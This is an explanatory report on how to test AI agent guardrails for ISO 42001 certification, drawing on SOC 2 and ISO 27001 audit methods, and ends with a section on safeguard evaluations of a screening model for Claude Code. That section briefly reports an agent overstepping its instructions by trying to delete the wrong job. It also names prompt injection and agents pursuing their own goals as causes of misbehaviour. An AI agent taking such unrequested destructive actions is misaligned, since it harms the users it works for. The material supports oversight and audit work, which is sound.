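# Testing whether AI agent guardrails work, for ISO 42001 and similar standards

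## What ISO 42001 asks for and what a guardrail is

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing artificial intelligence (AI) within an organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An organisation that follows it can ask an outside auditor for a certificate. The standard requires organisations to monitor whether their measures against AI risk are effective, but it does not prescribe a test for this.

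An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools, for example to send messages, run code or make payments. Companies that run agents normally use guardrails, which are measures that limit or check what the agents do. An auditor will eventually want evidence that the guardrails work, and the company has to decide for itself what evidence to provide, how much is enough, and how many failures it can tolerate.

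### Agents and four kinds of guardrail

ISO 42001 takes its vocabulary from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022. That standard defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, according to oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, a page from a standards partnership for connected devices. This definition is broader than the everyday one and arguably covers a robot vacuum cleaner. The agents that worry auditors are different because they chain actions together. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that each step can look harmless while the whole sequence is unacceptable.

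Koch's example is a purchasing agent that searches supplier catalogues, compares quotes and drafts orders. We use it here to illustrate all four kinds of guardrail.

- A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary software checks the same way every time. The agent can create an order only if the supplier is on an approved list.
- A permission limit restricts what the agent can reach at all. The agent holds login credentials for the purchasing system and none for payroll.
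- A screening model is a second AI model that reads what the agent is about to do and blocks it, changes it or passes it to a person. It might stop an email that reveals one supplier's quote to another.
- Human approval holds an action until a person agrees to it. Every purchase above 5,000 euros waits for a manager.

These guardrails fail in different ways, so no single test suits them all. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so a tester can often establish what it does by reading it and trying a few cases. A permission limit holds until somebody widens the credentials. A screening model has to classify text it has not processed before, and it makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases it stops. A human approver may read the first request of the day closely and approve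 the fortieth with little scrutiny. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding what controls an agent needs, accepts that a guardrail's detection may be imperfect and recommends that organisations also enforce serious prohibitions, where feasible, by some means that does not depend on how the agent interprets them.

Definitions of "guardrail" vary. Koch uses "runtime guardrail" only for mechanisms that intervene while the agent is acting, and Cuneo and colleagues list guardrails separately from authorisation, action limits and approval workflows. A broad definition that covers all four suits an ISO audit better, because the standard's definition of a control does not distinguish between them.

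### A standard for organisations, not for products

ISO 42001 is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how a product performs, so it contains no pass mark for an agent. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) contrasts this focus on processes with the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to particular AI systems according to their intended purpose.

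ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) states in its introduction, "This document avoids specific guidance on management processes". It leaves organisations free to combine generally accepted frameworks, other international standards and their own experience. A company that borrows a testing method from auditors in another field, or from AI researchers, is therefore using the standard as intended.

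ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 are the obvious places to borrow from. ISO/IEC 27001 is the corresponding standard for information security, which ISO describes as a framework for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. SOC 2 is an American type of report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. It belongs to *System and Organization Controls*, a family of reports from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body.

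The 2023 wording of ISO 42001 is still the one to use. Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), records its adoption as a European standard in March 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full ISO text unchanged, and the clauses discussed here follow that edition.

### The clauses that create the duty

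Clause 3.13 of ISO 42001 defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". A control can satisfy one part of this definition without the other. For example, a manager can approve or reject every large purchase, as planned, while fraudulent purchases continue at the same rate as before.

Clause 3.21 defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. Note 1 to the definition includes any process, policy, device or practice that has this effect. A written rule that staff must not give the agent payroll data is a control, and so is software that makes it impossible. Note 2 matters more for testing: "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect." A measure can therefore count as a control even if it has less effect than assumed, or none, so an organisation's list of controls is not evidence that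 they work.

Clause 6.1.3 governs how an organisation chooses its controls. The organisation starts from a risk assessment, chooses how to treat the risks, and determines every control the treatment needs. It then compares these controls with Annex A, a table of reference controls, to check that nothing necessary is missing. Under item d), it identifies any further controls it needs that are not in Annex A. Under item f), it writes a statement of applicability, which lists all the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

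Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to implement the controls it determined under 6.1.3 that relate to the operation of the management system, such as controls over the development and use of AI systems. The effectiveness of these controls "shall be monitored", and the organisation must consider corrective action where the intended results do not appear. Under the definition of effectiveness in 3.13, this means tracking, for each guardrail, how far the planned activity takes place and how far the planned result follows. The organisation can do neither unless somebody has written down the planned activity and the planned result.

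Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to implement its risk treatment plan and "verify its effectiveness". The plan exists to change a risk, so evidence that a piece of software was switched on cannot verify it. Clause 8.1 alone could be read as requiring only a dashboard that shows the screening model is online, because clause 3.20 defines monitoring as determining the status of a system, process or activity, but 8.3 makes that reading hard to defend. If a treatment is found to be ineffective, the organisation must review and revalidate it and update the plan. It must also keep records of the results of all its risk treatments.

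Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, when to do so, when to analyse the results, and which methods to use, "as applicable, to ensure valid results". It must also keep documented evidence of what it finds. The clause does not define "valid", and two auditors could reasonably differ over whether twenty test cases are enough, but the organisation must have some justification for its method. If a company tested its screening model with twenty emails, an auditor is entitled to ask why that gives a valid result.

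Clause 8.1 also requires the organisation to ensure control of externally provided processes, products and services that are relevant to the management system. A company that buys a screening model as a guardrail still has this duty, though the vendor's published accuracy figure may be useful evidence.

### What the annexes add

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups. Three of them bear most directly on testing.

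Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system and to specify criteria for their use. A.6.2.6 requires it to define and document what the system needs while it is running, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. A.6.2.8 requires it to keep event logs at least while the system is in use, and to decide at which other phases of the system's life to keep them.

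All three refer to "the AI system". Annex D supports counting ordinary software, such as a payment limit or an approval queue, as part of that system, although an organisation might argue otherwise. It notes that AI systems also contain components that use no AI, and that responsible use means taking account of the system as a whole. The annex is informative, not binding, but its approach makes sense because nobody can assess the risk of a purchasing agent while ignoring the rule that stops it paying unknown recipients.

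Annex B gives guidance on implementing the Annex A controls. ISO labels it normative, but its sentences mostly use "should" and "can", and organisations may extend it, modify it or define their own way of implementing a control. They do not have to justify in the statement of applicability which parts of the guidance they followed. An auditor therefore cannot treat a departure from Annex B as a breach in itself. Annex B is still the closest the standard comes to describing a good test, and three of its suggestions matter for guardrails.

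The verification guidance in B.6.2.4 says an evaluation plan can be based on reliability and safety requirements, "including acceptable error rates for the AI system performance". These rates can be lower for uses that need more rigour. The organisation should evaluate the system against its documented criteria, which implies that it sets the criteria before the evaluation. The guidance also mentions how well the test data represent the intended domain of use.

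For monitoring, B.6.2.6 recommends assessment methods that reflect real operating conditions as closely as possible. For a purchasing agent, that means testing with messy supplier emails, half-filled forms and long threads, as well as clean sentences written for the test.

The same guidance adds that some assessments can require the "controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data or processes". This closely resembles a seeded test, in which a tester deliberately gives a guardrail a known bad case to see whether it catches it. If no forged invoice arrived in the past six months, the logs from that period can't show whether the screening model would have stopped one, which is why a tester would submit one.

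B.6.2.6 also offers an example of a performance measure, the F1 score, and here a tester should be careful. F1 combines two quantities: precision, the share of flagged cases that really are bad, and recall, the share of bad cases that the system flags. If TP is the number of bad cases caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of acceptable cases wrongly flagged, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

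Suppose 1,000 orders include 10 bad ones. One screening model catches 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2 good orders, so its F1 is 12/18, or about 0.67. Another catches 8 and wrongly flags 6, which gives 16/24, the same 0.67. But the first model misses 40% of the bad orders and the second misses 20%. That difference is usually what the company most needs to know about a guardrail, so it should report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. The guidance allows this, since it calls for the organisation to identify all relevant metrics and how they depend on each other.

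### Why a guardrail needs its own entry

None of the 38 controls in Annex A is a guardrail. None covers limiting an agent's permissions, checking its actions before they take effect or holding a payment for approval. Annex A has no control for human oversight either, although some secondary sources suggest it does. Dhiman, for instance, maps the AI Act's human oversight requirement to "Annex A oversight controls". Human oversight is mentioned in the guidance in Annex B. Under B.8.2, the information that an organisation can give users includes how and when to override the system. Under B.9.3, human oversight can include reviewers who check the system's outputs and have authority to override its decisions. The corresponding Annex A controls, A.8.2 and A.9.3, require the organisation to provide necessary information to users and to document objectives for responsible use, but neither requires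 an override. It is worth looking up any control number from a vendor's checklist in the Annex A table before building a test on it.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes ISO 42001 and similar frameworks as intentionally high-level, clarifying what an organisation should govern and monitor but not where software should check an approval threshold or how it should block an unsafe action. Koch goes further and argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful controls when it acts.

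Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO documents, and the full text supports the claim only under a condition. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to determine *all* the controls that its risk treatment needs, whether or not Annex A lists them. If the risk assessment records that the purchasing agent might pay a fraudulent supplier, and the company decides to reduce that risk, it must include some measure in the statement of applicability. The agent can go without guardrails only if the company never identified the risk, or identified it and had a manager accept it. Both happen, so an auditor looking for a missing guardrail should check the risk assessment before Annex A.

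So the organisation adds its guardrails as its own controls under 6.1.3 d). A separate entry, such as "the agent cannot create an order for a supplier outside the approved list", states exactly what to test. It also brings the guardrail within clause 8.1, which requires the organisation to monitor the effectiveness of the controls determined under 6.1.3. The organisation could instead file its guardrails under an existing heading. A supplier whitelist, for example, arguably helps meet A.9.4, which requires the organisation to ensure that people use the AI system according to its intended uses. But the guardrail would then have no stated purpose of its own, and an auditor who tests A.9.4 may accept a user manual and a training record as enough.

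### Does it exist, did it run, did it help?

Koch distinguishes three questions that evidence about a guardrail can answer: what controls exist, whether they executed, and what effect they had. Many disputes between companies and auditors arise when an answer to one question is offered as if it settled another. ISO 42001 addresses all three.

| Question | Where it arises in ISO 42001 | Evidence for the 5,000-euro approval step | What the evidence leaves open |
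|---|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | 6.1.3 f), the statement of applicability; 8.1, the duty to implement | The threshold setting in the purchasing software | Whether orders actually pass through it |
| Did it run? | 8.1, records that processes went as planned; A.6.2.8, event logs; first half of 3.13 | A dated approval, from an authorised manager, for every order above 5,000 euros | Whether managers noticed the bad orders |
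| Did it reduce the risk? | 8.1, intended results; 8.3, verification; 9.1, valid methods; second half of 3.13 | The share of deliberately planted bad orders that managers rejected | Whether the planted orders resemble real fraud |

People most often skip checking whether a guardrail that runs also reduces the risk, perhaps because logs are easy to produce and look thorough. For example, an agent that needs to spend 9,000 euros might place two orders of 4,500, each below the threshold for approval. The approval step exists and ran correctly, since no order above the threshold escaped it, but it did nothing to reduce the risk of large spending without approval.

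Auditors have an older pair of terms for a closely related distinction, design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, sets them out in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when people operated it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it works as designed and the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. SOC 2 uses the same pair. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the fuller version of a SOC 2 report, called type 2, covers both the suitability of the controls' design and whether they operated effectively throughout a specified period. An agent's guardrail is therefore effective in design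 if it would meet its objective when operated as described, and effective in operation if it did operate as described throughout the period. The split orders are a failure of design, which checking approval records will not reveal.

ISO 42001 uses neither term, but it requires organizations to verify that treatment works, which means checking both, since a guardrail reduces risk only if its design is sound and it actually runs. An auditor can judge much of a fixed rule's design on paper. Judging a screening model's design requires measurement, because a description such as "blocks emails that disclose confidential quotes" doesn't show how many such emails the model would block. Auditors also consider the competence of the person performing a control, and the equivalent for a screening model is its measured ability to tell bad cases from good ones.

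Guardrail failures include deviations and misses. A deviation is an occasion on which the control did not operate as described. If the screening model crashed for an hour, each email that went out unscreened is a deviation. If the model read an email and wrongly passed it, the control ran and the result is a miss. Logs can show deviations but usually not misses, because the record of a wrongly passed email looks just like the record of a harmless one.

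Neither sort of failure automatically makes a guardrail ineffective. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor can consider an individual control effective even if it sometimes deviates, and the acceptable error rates in Annex B of ISO 42001 rest on a similar tolerance. The organisation has to set the rate itself, and can start from the criteria that clause 6.1.1 already requires it to maintain for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A screening model that misses one in fifty bad cases may be adequate for catching rude emails, but that rate could be far too high for stopping payments to a fraudster's account, where a single miss might cost more than the agent saves in a year.

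## How SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors test controls

Accountants have examined controls for SOC 2 reports since 2011, and certification bodies have audited companies against ISO 27001 since 2005. In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant tests the controls and reports each test with its result. In an ISO 27001 audit, the company has to evaluate its own controls, and the certification body checks that it does so and does some sampling itself. ISO 42001 follows the ISO 27001 model, so a company with guardrails on its agents will have to produce most of the test evidence itself, and SOC 2 practice is the better guide to what that evidence should look like.

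### SOC 2: an opinion on a company's own statement

SOC 2 is an attestation, which means an accountant gives an opinion on someone else's statement, in this case one made by the company's managers. The managers describe the system that serves their customers, list its controls and assert in writing that the controls meet certain criteria. The accountant gathers evidence and then agrees or disagrees.

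AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) contains criteria for controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company's managers decide which of these areas a SOC 2 report will cover. The criteria describe what controls should achieve, and the company chooses the controls. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, the accountant judges whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments to customers and its system requirements.

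A guardrail can therefore appear in a SOC 2 report under the existing criteria. If a vendor promises customers that its purchasing agent never places an order above 5,000 euros without approval, the vendor can list the approval step as a control, and the accountant will test it like any other.

Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that an October 2026 draft from AICPA would add points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring and prompt manipulation, among other subjects. Points of focus help an auditor judge whether a company meets a criterion, but they are not separate requirements. AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. A second proposal, which O'Bannon (2026) covers in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*,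 would change the criteria for describing the system.

The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have also launched an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

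*Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011), written by the chair of the responsible AICPA task force, explains the two types of SOC 2 report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the system description matches what exists and whether the controls are suitably designed, as of one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

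For the approval step, a Type 1 report might establish that on 30 June the threshold was 5,000 euros and the step could stop larger orders. It would not cover whether somebody raised the threshold in July.

According to the Journal of Accountancy article, a Type 2 report has no generally accepted minimum period. Managers choose the period, which must be long enough for the accountant to form an opinion. Three to twelve months is common. A reader should check the dates first, because a company that switched on its guardrail in September can still obtain a clean report for October to December.

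### One control from start to finish

Most companies have a control for removing access when staff leave. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* mentions immediate access restriction for terminated remote employees among the points of focus that AICPA revised in 2022. Suppose a company's policy requires the IT department to close all of a leaver's accounts within one working day of their last day, and its Type 2 report covers a calendar year.

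The auditor first obtains the population, which is every occasion in the year on which the control should have operated. Here that means a list of all 400 people who left, and it has to come from the personnel department. The IT department's list of closed accounts would omit any leaver IT was never told about, and those are the cases the auditor is looking for.

Next, the auditor checks that the list is complete. The auditor can watch somebody run the report and check the date range and filters, since a report that excludes contractors would omit any who left. The auditor can also reconcile the list with the payroll. If the payroll had 3,000 people at the start of the year, 520 joined and the list shows 400 leavers, then 3,120 should remain. If the payroll shows 3,105, the list may be missing 15 leavers, and the auditor needs an explanation before going further.

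The auditor then selects items to test. Linford & Co, an American firm that performs SOC examinations, describes four ways of doing this:

- In random selection, a number generator picks the items.
- In systematic selection, the auditor takes every tenth item, or whatever interval gives the right number.
- In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without a tool and tries to avoid bias.
- In block selection, the auditor takes neighbouring items, such as the five most recent.

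Only random selection counts as statistical sampling. Block selection is risky if the company improved its process shortly before the audit, because the most recent items will look better than the rest. Auditors testing an AI agent rarely have a good reason to avoid random selection, since the records are already in a database and drawing a random sample takes almost no effort.

Suppose the auditor draws 25 leavers, the sample size Linford & Co uses in its example of 389 employees. For each leaver, the auditor compares the last working day in the personnel record with the time each account closed. The system's log is better evidence than a help-desk ticket marked "done", because a technician can close a ticket without closing the account. If an account stayed open for nine days after the leaver's last day, the auditor records a deviation, even if nobody used the account in that time.

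Linford & Co would then extend the sample to 40 people, and to 60 after a second deviation. If it found a third, it would stop testing and conclude that the control was not operating effectively. The Type 2 report describes the test and its result, so a customer can decide whether a nine-day delay matters for its own data.

Every step of this test has an equivalent for an agent's guardrail. Companies are most likely to get the first step wrong. To test the 5,000-euro approval step, the tester has to take the population from a source that the guardrail doesn't control, such as the purchasing system's list of all orders or the bank's list of all payments. The approval tool's log is not enough, because it would omit any order that bypassed approval.

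Closing an account takes almost no judgement, so an auditor needs little evidence beyond proof that it happened on time. For a screening model, the same procedure would reveal deviations, such as an email that skipped the model, but not emails that the model checked and wrongly let through.

### Inquiry, observation, inspection, reperformance

Auditors can gather evidence about a control in four main ways, and some give stronger evidence than others. PCAOB AS 2201, a US standard for auditing financial reporting, does not govern SOC 2 or ISO audits, but its reasoning about evidence is not specific to finance. It ranks the procedures in the order below, from least evidence to most.

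| Procedure | For the leaver control, the auditor... | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | asks the IT manager how accounts get closed | Whether staff do what the manager describes |
| Observation | watches a technician close an account | Whether it also happens when no auditor is there |
| Inspection | compares leaving dates with system logs | Whether the logs cover every system the leaver could use |
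| Reperformance | repeats the company's quarterly check of active accounts against the list of leavers, and compares results | Whether accounts stayed open too long between checks |

Under AS 2201, inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence that a control is effective. Linford & Co applies much the same rule to SOC examinations. A meeting in which an engineer explains how an AI guardrail works, a common form of evidence, is therefore not enough on its own. The explanation may be accurate and is a sensible way to start, but the auditor also has to examine other evidence.

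Under the standard, the ranking holds only "ordinarily", and the best choice depends on the control. For example, some controls leave no documents to inspect. Reperformance is strong because the auditor reaches a result independently and can compare it with the company's. Running the same emails through the same screening model again lacks this independence, because the model will probably repeat its mistakes. To reperform this control in the auditor's sense, a person has to read the emails and decide which ones the model should have stopped.

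The PCAOB also expects auditors to gather more evidence for riskier controls. An automated control is generally lower risk than one that depends on a person, if the company has effective general controls over its IT, such as limits on who can change the software. Risk rises when a control is more complex or involves more significant judgements.

A spending limit written in code is automated and simple, and both factors point to lighter testing. A screening model is also automated, but it makes a judgement about every email, so a company can't justify light testing by automation alone.

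Auditors also generally need less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. A few missed cases can be enough to fail a guardrail, even though catching the same number would be weak evidence that it works.

### ISO 27001: a three-year cycle of audits

In an ISO 27001 audit, by contrast, the certification body decides whether the company's information security management system meets the standard. It examines individual controls mainly for evidence of whether that system works.

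ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets out the audit cycle, which starts with a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the auditor checks the company's readiness by reading its documents, including the statement of applicability, and finding out whether internal audits and management reviews are under way. In stage 2, the auditor examines whether the company has put the system into practice and whether the system is effective. A certificate lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between the first audit and the recertification audit, which takes place before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole system.

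Such an audit would also cover the leaver control. Control 5.18 of ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO, 2022) requires the company to provide, review, modify and remove access rights in line with its own policy. The company's policy sets a time limit of one working day, so the auditor would apply the same limit as in the SOC 2 test.

The depth of testing can vary widely in ISO 27001 audits. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for appropriate sampling but sets no sample sizes, and it lists interviews, observation, and review of documents and records as methods. An auditor might check five employees who left the company in stage 2 and none at the next surveillance visit. The auditor does not have to reconcile the list of departed employees with the payroll, although a good one may ask where the list came from.

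The company does much of the testing itself. Clause 9.2 of ISO 27001 requires it to run internal audits at planned intervals to check whether its management system meets its own requirements and the standard's, and whether the system is effectively implemented and maintained. The company must choose auditors who will be objective and impartial.

The PCAOB says an external auditor should not use the work of people with a low degree of objectivity, however competent they are. A similar concern applies to testing guardrails. An engineer who built a screening model is often the best person to suggest difficult test cases, but should not also decide whether the model passed.

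### Do certification auditors test controls technically?

They do so only to a limited degree. Several standards bear on the question, and their numbers are easy to confuse.

- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certification of management systems of every kind.
- ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds requirements for certifiers of information security management systems. It replaced ISO/IEC 27006:2015 in 2024.
- ISO/IEC 27004 is guidance for companies on measuring information security.
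- ISO/IEC TS 27008 is guidance on assessing information security controls, including technical assessment.

An annex to the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006 marks the ISO 27001 reference controls for which "system testing" is possible or recommended. The annex is guidance, not a requirement, and system testing here means looking directly at a system, for example at its settings. An auditor might ask an administrator to open the staff directory and show that a former employee's account is inactive. Trying to break in with the former employee's old password would go well beyond what the annex describes.

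ISO/IEC TS 27008 is more detailed, but its main users are a company's own reviewers and the specialists the company hires. The first edition (2011) stated that it was not intended for management system audits.

Time also limits what a certification auditor can test. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006 gives 12 auditor days as the starting point for the first audit of an organisation with 86 to 125 people. An auditor who spent all 12 days on the 93 reference controls in ISO 27001, and none on the standard's main clauses, would have about an hour for each control.

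Checking that a company tests its own controls well is arguably a better use of an outside auditor's twelve days than testing a few controls thoroughly, because the auditor visits once a year and the company can notice a failure in any week. However, a customer who receives an ISO certificate cannot tell whether the company's own tests were rigorous or superficial, while a SOC 2 Type 2 report at least lists the tests the accountant performed.

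A certification auditor will probably ask for the company's own records of its guardrail tests, pick out a few, and ask why the test method is sound, rather than attack the guardrails.

### What counts as a valid measurement

Clause 9.1 of both ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 requires methods that ensure valid results. ISO 27001 also includes a test of validity that ISO 42001 lacks: "The methods selected should produce comparable and reproducible results to be considered valid." In ISO's drafting rules, "should" marks a recommendation, but an auditor can reasonably expect a company to explain any departure from it.

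ISO/IEC 27004 uses the same idea. According to The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 27004:2016 27004-5.3*, the relevant clause calls for results that are valid, comparable, reproducible and useful for decisions. The standard also separates performance measures, which track whether planned activity took place, from effectiveness measures, which track what it achieved. These match the two halves of ISO 42001's definition of effectiveness. For the leaver control, a performance measure is the share of accounts that IT closed within one day, while an effectiveness measure might be the number of working accounts that still belong to former staff.

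ISO 42001 uses similar language in clause 6.1.2, which requires a risk assessment process whose repeated use can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" (text as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards). It would be odd to assess a risk by a repeatable method and then measure the guardrail meant to control it by an unrepeatable one. The ISO 27001 wording is therefore a sensible working definition of "valid" for ISO 42001 too, though an auditor could not cite it as an ISO 42001 requirement.

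Guardrail test results are comparable if a company can use them to tell whether the guardrail has changed. If it tested its screening model on 50 crude scam emails in March and 50 subtle ones in June, it could not tell from the two miss rates whether the model improved. Results are reproducible if a second tester would also get them by following the same written procedure. Because a screening model may answer differently when given the same email twice, the tester should look for a similar miss rate across repeated runs, not identical answers.

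Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, by contrast, auditors should vary their tests from year to year, partly to make them unpredictable. If the people who run a control know which cases are coming, they can prepare for those and neglect the rest. Engineers can likewise tune a model to a familiar test set. A company can satisfy both aims by keeping a fixed set of cases for comparison and adding a new set each time, with separate results for each.

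ISO 42001 is stricter than ISO 27001 in two other respects. It requires a company to monitor the effectiveness of its controls (8.1) and to verify that risk treatment works (8.3). The corresponding clauses of ISO 27001 require neither, although its clause 9.1 includes controls among the things a company may need to monitor and measure. ISO 27001 also requires the company to decide who will measure and who will evaluate the results. A company certified to ISO 27001 may already have a measurement procedure that it can extend to guardrails, but it should check that the procedure covers what each control achieves as well as whether the control ran.

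### How ISO/IEC 42006 applies the model to AI

ISO 42001 came out in December 2023, but ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify companies against it, came out only in July 2025. In the 19 months between, certification bodies could use the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, but there was no published international standard for auditing AI management systems. A company certified in 2024 may hold its certificate until 2027 based on an initial audit from that period, although later surveillance audits can apply the newer rules.

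ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certification bodies and the accreditation bodies that assess them. An accreditation body checks that a certification body is competent and impartial. Certification bodies can operate without accreditation, so a customer who receives an ISO 42001 certificate should look for an accreditation body's mark on it.

The standard's contents list (ISO, 2025) includes the familiar cycle of initial certification, surveillance, recertification and special audits. It also shows that the standard adds most on the competence of the certifier's staff. About five pages cover this, with separate clauses on general technical competence, specific technical competence, and how individuals demonstrate their knowledge and experience. Another clause covers outside technical experts, whom a certifier may need if none of its own auditors can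 judge an evaluation of a screening model.

Audit time takes up even more space. A binding annex of rules and a second annex of worked examples together fill 14 of the document's 31 pages. The rules matter because certifiers compete for clients and shorter audits cost less.

The standard gives much less space to how the audit is done. The clause on conducting audits shares a single page with the clauses on the certification decision and on maintaining certification. The three annexes cover audit time, examples of audit time and a template for the certificate. None corresponds to the annex in ISO/IEC 27006:2015 that marks controls for system testing. An ISO 42001 auditor deciding how closely to examine a payment limit or a screening model therefore has less guidance than an information security auditor examining an ordinary access control.

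Two auditors may therefore expect quite different evidence for the same guardrail. A company can reduce this uncertainty by asking the certifier before the audit who will assess the guardrails, what that person's background is, and how much audit time they will have for it. The company should also write down why it chose its test method, since the auditor may have no standard method to compare it with.

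### "We have had no incidents"

Under paragraph B9 of the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors of financial reporting must test a control directly to find out whether it is effective. They also check the figures in the accounts, but they cannot infer that a control is effective from the absence of errors there. Companies often make a similar inference about guardrails, offering a clean record as evidence that a guardrail works.

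The rule binds auditors of US listed companies, not ISO certifiers, but its logic applies to any control because a clean record has several possible explanations. The guardrail may have stopped every bad case, no bad case may have arisen, another control may have stopped the bad cases, or something may have gone wrong without anyone noticing.

Some simple arithmetic shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose a purchasing agent sends 10,000 emails a year, and one in 25,000 would reveal a supplier's confidential quote if nothing stopped it. Without any guardrail, the company should expect 0.4 leaks a year. If leaks occur independently of each other, the probability of a year without one is about

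e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67.

A screening model that catches nothing at all would give the company a clean year two times out of three. A model that catches 90% of bad emails would bring the expected number of leaks down to 0.04, and the probability of a clean year up to e^(−0.04) ≈ 0.96. If the company began the year thinking that its model was equally likely to be the useless one or the good one, a clean year should raise its confidence in the good one only to

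0.96 / (0.96 + 0.67) ≈ 59%.

This assumes the company would notice every leak. If it would notice only half, the figure falls to about 54%, so the company would have learned almost nothing from a year without incidents.

The argument is stronger where bad cases are frequent and failures are hard to overlook. If 200 forged invoices reached the agent last year and none led to a payment, something must have stopped them. But it may have been the list of approved suppliers or the bank, so the company still would not know what the screening model contributed.

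Under the same PCAOB paragraph, the absence of errors should inform the auditor's assessment of risk, and so how much testing a control needs. A company with a long clean record and plenty of bad cases in its traffic can argue for a smaller test, but not for skipping the test.

AS 2201 applies similar reasoning to weaknesses that an auditor has already found. Their severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect an error, not on whether one has occurred. If a tester gets a forged invoice past the purchasing agent's guardrails, the company cannot dismiss the finding just because no real fraudster has tried it yet.

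### The three compared

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | An independent accountant | A certification body, in addition to the company's internal auditors | A certification body, with ISO/IEC 42006 as the AI-specific standard for its work, in addition to internal auditors |
| Against what | The Trust Services Criteria, the company's commitments to customers and its system requirements | The clauses of the standard and the controls in the company's statement of applicability | The clauses of the standard and the controls in the statement of applicability, including any guardrails the company has added |
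| Over what period | A stated past period, commonly three to twelve months | A three-year certificate, with an audit at least every calendar year and no fixed period for testing a control | The same three-year cycle |
| With which tests | Inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance, often on a sample from a complete population | Interviews, observation, records and some direct looks at systems, plus the company's own measurements under 9.1 | Interviews, observation and records, plus the company's own monitoring under 8.1, verification under 8.3 and measurements under 9.1 |
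| What the reader receives | A report for restricted use, with the system description, management's assertion, the accountant's opinion, and the tests and results | A certificate that states its scope, without test results | A certificate that states its scope, without test results |

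## What evaluations of agent safeguards measure and what they miss

Audit records rarely show how many bad emails a screening model lets through, so someone has to test it with emails already known to be bad. AI researchers and developers call such tests safeguard evaluations and run them on many kinds of protective measures.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a fairly complete evaluation of a guardrail on a working agent. The agent, Claude Code, writes software by editing files and running commands, and by default it needs the user's approval for these steps. Users were approving 93% of the requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes an alternative, auto mode, in which a screening model approves or blocks the riskier steps.

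### How an evaluation is built

An evaluation needs a claim that its results could contradict. "The guardrail keeps the agent safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim for the purchasing agent would be that its screening model blocks at least 95% of emails that reveal one supplier's quote to another, and wrongly blocks at most 1% of other emails.

The claim should also include why the agent might do the wrong thing, because a guardrail can work well against one cause and badly against another. Anthropic distinguishes four causes: an agent may go further than the user wanted while trying to help, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an outsider planted in something it read, or pursue a goal of its own. The company tuned its screening model to the first two because it had examples of both from internal testing.

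The tester then chooses tasks in which the agent could plausibly do either the right or the wrong thing, and prepares good and bad cases. Bad cases measure the miss rate and good cases measure the false-alarm rate. Anthropic used three sets:

- 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code.
- 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. In a similar incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.
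- 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

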